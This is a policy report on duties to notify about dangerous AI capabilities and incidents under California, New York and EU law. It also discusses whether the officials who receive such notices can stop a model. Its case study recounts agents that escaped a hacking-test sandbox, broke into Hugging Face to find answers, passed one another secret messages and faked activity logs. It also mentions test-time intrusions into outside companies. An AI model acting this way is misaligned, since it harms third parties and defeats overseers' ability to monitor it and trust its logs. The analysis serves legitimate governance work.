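# Mandatory disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities and incidents, and whether notification is enough

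## What a duty to notify is, and how it differs from a veto

A duty to notify is a legal or contractual obligation to tell a named recipient about a defined fact within a set time. Airlines, drug makers and operators of nuclear plants have worked under such duties for decades. Governments are now extending them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025. A veto is a recipient's power to prevent an act, and a law can create a duty to notify without granting that power.

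Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it can break into the networks of real companies without human help. The law requires the developer to tell an official within a few days, and the developer does so. Some laws then let the official do little more than file the report and telephone the companies at risk, while others let the official keep the model off the market.

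In the United States, even the duty to notify is patchy. CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, explained in September 2026 that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a sector-specific rule. Both notification and veto laws are now under discussion there. After the November 2026 congressional elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin listed mandatory incident reporting to Congress and "kill switches" among measures that might attract supermajorities, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

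### The six parts of the duty

A duty to notify has six parts: who must report, what triggers a report, who receives it, how soon it is due, what it must contain, and what the recipient may do with it. Legislators can draft the first five carefully and still not specify what the recipient may do.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observed that in other fields, mandatory reporting duties usually fall on businesses, while users and the public may report voluntarily. In the example, the choice of reporter is easy because only the developer knows the test result. The choice is harder for events in the outside world, because the developer may be among the last to hear of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

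The trigger is the fact that makes a report due. A trigger such as "can break into real networks" leaves open whether a break-in on a replica counts, and how much human help disqualifies the result. For *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. With vague definitions, companies that fear liability will probably report everything and swamp the recipient, while companies that doubt their legal protection will probably keep quiet. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, had this weakness. It called for the results of safety tests, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), it never required companies to run particular tests or report that a particular capability had emerged. The same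 paper recommends a wide buffer between the capabilities that a developer must report and those that would trigger a pause. Apollo Research, which works on AI testing and governance, also wants developers to share early signs of a high-impact capability as soon as they identify them, before deployment.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government body needs in order to receive reports: enough security to keep them secret, the technical competence to understand them, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. A body may well have some of these and lack the rest.

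A reporting deadline runs from a stated moment, and the choice of moment can matter as much as the number of days. Listed companies in the United States have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, but only once they determine that it is material to investors. California allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" and 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. In November 2026 a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom proposed cutting the 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). For the developer in the example, a 15-day deadline does little harm if release is three months away, but if release is next week, the model may be public before the official is notified.

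Whether the official can do anything useful with a notification depends on what it contains. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers supply evidence of what the system can do (finding and exploiting software flaws, writing malware, copying itself), their test results, and a description of their safeguards, including when these failed. Such a document is itself dangerous, because an attacker who intercepted it would learn where to look for weaknesses.

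The recipient's power to act on a notification is easily confused with the penalty for failing to notify. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, sets a 72-hour deadline, names the authority to be notified, and imposes fines for failing to notify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats this combination as typical of mature regimes. (For serious AI incidents, the same survey found 27 operative provisions and 78 confirmed absences.) Such fines give companies a financial reason to report, but they don't give the authority any power over the danger itself.

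### Capabilities, near-misses and incidents

The example concerns a dangerous capability, meaning that the model can do something harmful but has not done it. An incident is an event in which a model, or the theft or misuse of one, caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Wei and Heim place these in a sequence that runs from hazard to situation to either near miss or harm event. In the example, the model's skill at intrusion is the hazard. If the developer releases the model and a customer uses it to target a hospital's network, that is a situation. It becomes a near miss if the hospital's staff shut the intruder out before any records leak, and a harm event if records do leak.

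A report of the capability can reach the official before any of this happens, while the developer still controls the model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders can get ahead of attackers only if hostile actors do not yet know that the capability exists, or know but cannot access a system that has it. While either condition holds, the official can warn the operators of exposed networks, and the developer can use the model to find and fix flaws in those networks, since finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it.

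That window closes when rivals catch up or someone steals the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives early examples. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google DeepMind had a model that outperformed it on many benchmarks. Within a week of Meta's restricted release of LLaMA, users had posted its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on public websites.

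An incident report usually comes too late to prevent the harm it describes, because reporting deadlines, however short, start after the event. It can still cut short a harm in progress or help other companies avoid a similar one. Near-miss reports offer some of the same lessons without the harm. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

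Legal definitions do not follow these distinctions neatly. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's "critical safety incident" also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Neither definition clearly covers the developer in the example, whose model only showed in a test what it could do.

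Capability reports have their own weaknesses. They depend on developers looking for dangerous capabilities, and Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues that many risks also depend on context and appear only after deployment. Testing can also cause an incident. According to CNA, Anthropic said that Claude models broke into the systems of three outside companies during cybersecurity tests.

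### The early case for reporting

Researchers argued for reporting before California or the European Union had a law on frontier models in force, mainly on the grounds that governments did not know what the companies knew. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed three building blocks for regulation: safety standards, visibility for regulators, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Visibility meant disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Without it, they argued, regulators would aim at the wrong targets or write rules that caused unintended harm.

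Kolt and colleagues developed the point the following year. They hoped reporting would raise awareness of risks and push careless developers towards better practice, because outsiders could check developers' claims. Their third goal was again regulatory visibility. As evidence that regulators needed it, they pointed to early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which had failed to address foundation models, the broad systems on which chatbots run. If a developer reported a new cyber capability, national security experts could propose further tests or governance measures. They wanted the recipients of reports to have legal authority to respond, but did not specify which powers over a model that authority should include.

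Anderljung and colleagues went further, arguing that any enforcement depends on adequate information, so reporting would lay the groundwork for penalties and, for the highest-risk activities, licences. They also judged that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, and that licensing those models could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. That judgement needs reassessing after the intrusions of 2026, but the argument for establishing reporting before penalties and licences does not depend on it.

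### Five levels of power

The recipient of a notice may have anything from no power to a complete veto. The table shows five levels of that power, using the example of the developer who wants to release the model.

| Power of the official | If the official does nothing | Who must act to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Release may go ahead at once | The developer, or some other authority |
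| Notice with a waiting period | Release may go ahead when the period ends | The developer, or some other authority before the period ends |
| Notice with a power to issue stop orders | Release may go ahead at once | The official, by ordering a halt |
| Prior approval, silence permits | Release may go ahead after the deadline | The official, by refusing in time |
| Prior approval, silence forbids | Release remains unlawful | Nobody |

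If the law requires only notice, the official can warn, advise and ask. California's and New York's laws are of this kind, and developers report to a state office that cannot stop a model. The developer decides whether to go ahead with the release, unless a court or another agency has separate grounds to intervene. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early paper on what should follow a bad test result, said it was still unclear what developers should do if evaluators found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It proposed that all frontier developers pause certain work together, which would still be the companies' decision.

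A waiting period bars the developer from releasing the model for a set time after giving notice, say 60 days. The official cannot forbid the release, but network operators can use the interval to repair their systems, and the official can look for someone with the power to intervene. If the official finds nobody, the release goes ahead on day 61. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a related delay of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one.

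A stop order is a legally binding instruction to halt or restrict something already under way. The official must act, and needs the evidence and courage to do so. Newsom's panel proposed giving California this power, which it now lacks. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, and a court would review it afterwards. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

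Small changes in drafting alter who has to act. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, compares what the two companies told California. Anthropic would let the state's attorney general ask a court for a temporary suspension once an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm, so an assessor, a prosecutor and a judge would all have to act. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises, so the developer would have to act first. OpenAI also pointed out that a developer cannot always switch off independent copies of a model whose weights it has published. An order issued after publication may therefore have little effect.

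Under prior approval, release is forbidden by default. In one version, the prohibition ends on a fixed date unless an official has refused the release. This resembles a waiting period, because the developer can release the model if the official does nothing, but here a refusal is binding. In the other version, the developer needs explicit approval, so an understaffed office delays safe models along with dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues described a deployment licence of this second kind, under which the developer would have to show that it met set safety standards before wide release, as a drug maker must show that it has tested a medicine.

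Even a complete veto blocks only the act it covers. A developer barred from releasing a model could still use it internally, and someone could steal it from the company's servers. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing deployment might not be enough, and that development might need a licence too.

### The dispute over whether notice suffices

Those who favour notice as a light and sufficient first step argue that officials can't yet judge models well enough to approve them, because the methods are immature. Anderljung and colleagues expected governments to need stronger powers eventually, but warned that premature rules could become hard to change and that regulators without expertise risk capture by the industry they oversee. Cost is another objection. Amodei's wider plan includes a government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the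 president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups cannot. A bare duty to report costs less and can teach officials what they would need to know before taking on stronger powers.

Evidence from other industries also suggests that people can be less candid when they report to a body with power over them. Wei and Heim describe the US system for voluntary aviation safety reports, which the aviation regulator handed over to NASA. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, the move helped win the trust of the people who report. This evidence applies less directly to compulsory reports, which usually go to regulators in the nine industries Wei and Heim studied.

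The opposing view is that notice without the power to act only records a danger. O'Brien and colleagues, who advocate reporting, wrote that it has value only if it leads to concrete action when necessary. According to a similar proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, nobody in the US government is clearly responsible for responding to particular AI threats, and defenders might get too little lead time. A report does not end the danger any sooner if nobody has charged the office receiving it with acting on it. Amodei also argues that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance, including by holdouts.

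The two camps disagree less about the model in the example than about its developer. If the developer delays release while network operators make repairs, notice was enough and a veto would have added little. If the developer hears the official's warning and releases the model anyway, an official who has only a right to notice cannot stop it. Newsom's panel proposed a shutdown power to use against companies like this, which refuse to contain a dangerous system themselves.

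## California and New York: reports to a state office that cannot stop a model

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a kill switch. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A state official then said that the law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

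### Who must report, and what

SB 53 requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

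The trigger is a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass.
3. "Loss of control" over a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

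A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

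According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators responded to the bill's opponents by narrowing some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer written after the signing, traces the words "death or bodily injury" in the first and third definitions to these late amendments. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

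The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet one of the four definitions. A model that had escaped and was about to injure someone would not necessarily qualify, because the third definition requires the injury to have happened.

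The report must give the date of the incident, a short and plain statement of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The statute does not require test results or an account of which safeguards failed, both of which Kolt and colleagues wanted regulators to receive.

A dangerous capability that a developer finds in a test meets none of the four definitions, so the state can learn of it only through two other documents. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, but it may wait until the day of release, which leaves no time for anyone to react beforehand. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule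 that the developer chooses, so a model could be in use inside the company for most of a quarter before the Office hears of it.

### After a report arrives

Cal OES takes reports through an online portal. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the portal and invites incident reports from developers and the public, as well as the summaries on internal use. Staff must review developers' submissions and may review the public's. The codified section on reporting, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, sets no deadline for the review and no standard for what reviewers should decide.

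The Office or the attorney general may then choose to pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. The list of recipients leaves out the victim of an attack and the operators of networks that the same model might attack next. The section doesn't require officials to warn these people, though it doesn't forbid them from doing so without forwarding the report.

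Access is even tighter for the summaries on internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. Both kinds of document are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot request them. The public may eventually see an annual summary of the incidents the Office has reviewed, with the details anonymised and aggregated. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. Because the summary is anonymised, readers won't learn which models were involved, as CalMatters pointed out.

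SB 53 gives nobody in this chain the power to hold a model back. The Office can receive, review and forward reports. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report, for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or for breaking its own published safety framework. A court can impose a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The Act provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowing employees from retaliation. The legislators, governor or federal officials who receive a report may have powers under other laws, but SB 53 does not add to them.

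The Act's closest equivalent to a power to stop a release is the safety framework that each large developer must publish, describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and weighs them before releasing a model. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes the commitments in these frameworks as legally binding. If a company promised never to release a model above a certain level of risk and did so anyway, the attorney general could seek a fine. But the company decides what to promise, and it may change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if they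 approached certain red lines.

### Was OpenAI required to report the Hugging Face breach?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill. They escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The statute clearly supports him on three of the four definitions, but the fourth is harder to decide.

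*Access to model weights.* Public accounts describe stolen credentials and access to a production database. They do not describe the theft of a frontier model's weights. Even if the agents had taken some, nobody has reported an injury, and the definition requires one. (The Act's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider version of this definition that also counts damage to property, but it does not govern what companies must report.)

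*Harm from a catastrophic risk.* The agents' conduct fits this definition well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the definition also requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no public estimate of the harm comes close to either threshold.

*Loss of control.* The escape is hard to describe as anything but a loss of control. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only inside the test environment. The law also requires death or bodily injury, and again there was none. If the explainer is right about when legislators added those words, the earlier draft would probably have required a report.

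*Deception of the developer.* This kind of incident does not require an injury. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive way to defeat monitoring. OpenAI might answer that the deception must be "against the frontier developer", and that agents could fake a log for another reason, such as misleading the software that scored the test.

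The exception for evaluations is also narrow. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and had switched off the models' safety filters for that purpose. On a literal reading, the exception does not apply. A lawyer for the company could reply that a hacking test prompts a model to get around controls of every kind, including the developer's.

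The last requirement is that the deception "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act does not say how much of an increase is material, and the developer is the first to judge. About 700 agents had joined an attack on a real company, which is at least some evidence that a larger disaster had become more likely. One could still argue that an event with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage remained unlikely.

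So a report was arguably due under the fourth definition. Snow's statement does not settle the matter, because he spoke before METR and its fellow investigators published their findings in late August. A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the faked logs fell outside the law.

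A report filed within 15 days would not have stopped the attack. KQED noted that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI then disclosed the breach publicly, and a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. A duty to report near-misses might have done more. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack, and a notice then could have prompted questions while the attack was still preventable. The outside investigators could not examine the May activity because OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

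As of November 2026, there is no public evidence that any company has filed an incident report under SB 53 or paid a penalty for failing to. The reports are confidential, so companies may have filed some without the public knowing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack and sued OpenAI in November. CalMatters described the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks, which is a different claim from failing to report them.

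### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, crediting California's law as its basis. CalMatters reported that legislators were expected to rewrite much of it the following year to match California's language, so the bill they originally passed is a poor guide to the duties that will apply. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen consider it "quite similar" to California's SB 53 apart from two main differences. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and to produce more detailed safety frameworks.

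The shorter deadline helps only when an event counts as an incident. If New York's definitions follow California's as closely as Kodama and Chen's comparison suggests, a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would raise the same dispute there, and a developer that concluded it did not have to report could ignore a 72-hour deadline as easily as a 15-day one.

According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a state body called DIGIT will monitor incidents and enforce the RAISE Act. Matias and Zhang call the Act an important step, but argue that it does not equip the state to monitor or govern the risks from agents or from models that are more capable, more efficient or openly published. They object in part that the law selects developers by the resources they use for training, whereas the danger from an agent depends more on its autonomy, where it runs and which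 tools it can use. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never learn what a stranger's copy has done, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain. They also warn that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file.

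Illinois also followed California's approach in SB 315, and added yearly independent audits from 2028. The audits address a weakness in California's SB 53, under which the developer decides whether an event meets the law's definition of an incident and no outsider routinely checks. An auditor who can read the company's logs might find an incident it failed to report, and that possibility may make companies less willing to leave incidents unreported. But the auditor could find the incident many months after it happened, and an audit does not by itself stop a release.

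Audits also depend on the auditor's independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories so that the labs will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

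### What defenders and critics say

Ziosi and twelve co-authors give the fullest defence of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the reasoning, and the state checks their claims. On this view, the law deliberately gives the state no veto, because officials would first need a record of what goes wrong.

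Defenders also value having comparable facts from every company. In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that voluntary reporting by developers was neither consistent nor sufficient. Rishi Bommasani, a member of a Stanford group that tracks AI transparency, told CalMatters that of 13 companies his group had studied, only three regularly carried out incident reports. He added that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

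The Governor of California's signing announcement (2025) emphasised accountability through protection for whistleblowers and a civil penalty for companies that don't comply. The penalty lets the attorney general sue a company that hides a critical incident, even if the incident itself broke no other law. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, judged the penalties relatively weak, even compared with those in the EU's AI Act.

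The argument from evidence holds only if reports arrive, and the public knows of no report to the state about the most prominent AI incident of the law's first year. Most of what the public knows about the incident came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own disclosures and investigators OpenAI chose to admit. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

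Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which decided the Hugging Face case.

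Advocates of tighter regulation want to lower the threshold in that definition to catch events like the recent hacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). By August, OpenAI was also proposing that developers should have to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover what happened at Hugging Face without requiring an injury. However, the quoted wording concerns monitoring, and a company can monitor for such conduct without telling anyone what it finds.

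Another complaint is secrecy. KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, and observed that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. The legislature says incident reports are confidential because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details of an attack, but a weaker one for still withholding the company's name a year later.

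Wiener and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, regret that the stronger bill was vetoed. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and Calvin said it could have led to mandatory audits and an obligation to prevent loss of control. Both had supported stricter legislation, and nobody can test what a vetoed bill would have achieved. Its kill switch would have been of limited use in July, because a company cannot shut down an attack it does not yet know its models are carrying out. Audits of OpenAI's test environment seem more likely to have helped. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, said he had no regrets and preferred federal regulation, which could override SB 53.

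Newsom has since moved towards the critics. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend how companies could report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and the resulting November proposals include wider reporting and the power to issue stop orders. According to UA.News, the state would have to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each order and update its safety guidance. This would expand the Office's role beyond filing reports or passing them on. The proposals will not be binding until the legislature passes them. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. The Office's first annual summary of incidents is due the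 same month.

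## The European Union: reports to an office that can restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the most powerful general-purpose models under the supervision of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers send their notices to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. Unlike California's state officials, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

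### Three notices

A developer's first notice concerns the amount of computing used to train its model. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, which is a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros.

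The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the current text, which requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. According to the Act's recital 112, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers reserve computing power long in advance, so they usually learn this before training ends. The notice may therefore arrive months before the model is finished. But it only has to show that the model meets the threshold, and at that stage the developer may not know what the model will be able to do.

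The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model that its developer has not reported as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer that objects to the designation must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

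The second notice, due around release, is the one that should disclose a dangerous capability. It is required by the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to give the AI Office a "model report" by the time they put a model on the market. The report describes the model, its risks and safeguards, and the developer's reasons for releasing it. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter interim version.

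Outside evaluators may learn about the capability before the AI Office does. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, so an evaluator could discover that a model is good at hacking about a month before the AI Office reads about it.

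The third notice covers serious incidents. Article 55 requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to track and document these, and to report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code turns "undue delay" into fixed deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved. Kodama and Chen list them by type of harm:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
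| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Loss of life | 10 days |
| Other grave harm, whether to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

A theft of weights is reportable here even if nobody is hurt, whereas California requires a death or an injury.

The first report must say when the incident happened, what harm it did and to whom, how events unfolded, how the model was involved, and what the company is doing about it. An analysis of the root cause can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company practices, signatories must also search media reports, research papers and incident databases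 for incidents, and offer a reporting channel to users and to businesses that build on the model. This should help with incidents that happen far from the developer. In 2025 the institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information on any.

### What changes for a company that did not sign

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, and Meta declined. Meta still has to notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold and report serious incidents. But the model report, the list of required contents and the deadlines of 2 to 15 days come from the Code, so they bind only signatories. If Meta took three weeks to report a death, the Commission could not rely on the ten-day limit and would have to argue that the delay was undue.

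A company that does not sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about how they work.

### What the Commission may do with a notice

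The AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate a model, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act arranges these powers roughly in order of severity. Article 91 covers requests for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes.

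Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only where its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Before making a request, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can make any promises the developer makes legally binding.

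A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses access to a model or gives misleading information.

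### One report, step by step

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose model can break into real companies' networks, has signed the Code and plans to release the model in Europe on 1 September. In February it commits enough computing power to pass the threshold, and it notifies the Commission within two weeks. The notice does not mention hacking, because training has barely begun.

In July, tests reveal the model's hacking skill. The developer doesn't owe a new notice, since it has already reported crossing the threshold and the model has harmed nobody. So the AI Office may first read about the skill in the model report on 1 September. If the Office has accepted a delay, the full report may arrive on 22 September, three weeks after customers get the model.

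A developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to respond to its report. The Act sets no deadline for a response and does not forbid release in the meantime. The main check before release is the developer's own promise, in the Code, to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Suppose that on 5 October a customer uses the model to disrupt an electricity company's control systems. If the developer learns of its model's role the next day, the first report is due on 8 October. If tracing the attack to the model takes two weeks, the deadline moves two weeks later.

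The Commission might then ask for logs and test results and wait for the reply. If the reply is poor, the Commission can evaluate the model, which requires access, equipment and people who know how to test for hacking skills. A structured dialogue could come next, followed by a request to restrict the model. The Act gives the Commission no deadline for any of these steps, and the model can stay on sale throughout. In an emergency the Commission might move faster, because Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a restriction. But it would have to defend that decision in court against a company with a lot of money at stake.

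### The record so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model developers before the authorities, so he may have seen the requests.

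According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under a part of the Act that covers AI systems rather than models, a company need not answer a "simple" request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes Article 91 requests to model developers as legally binding.

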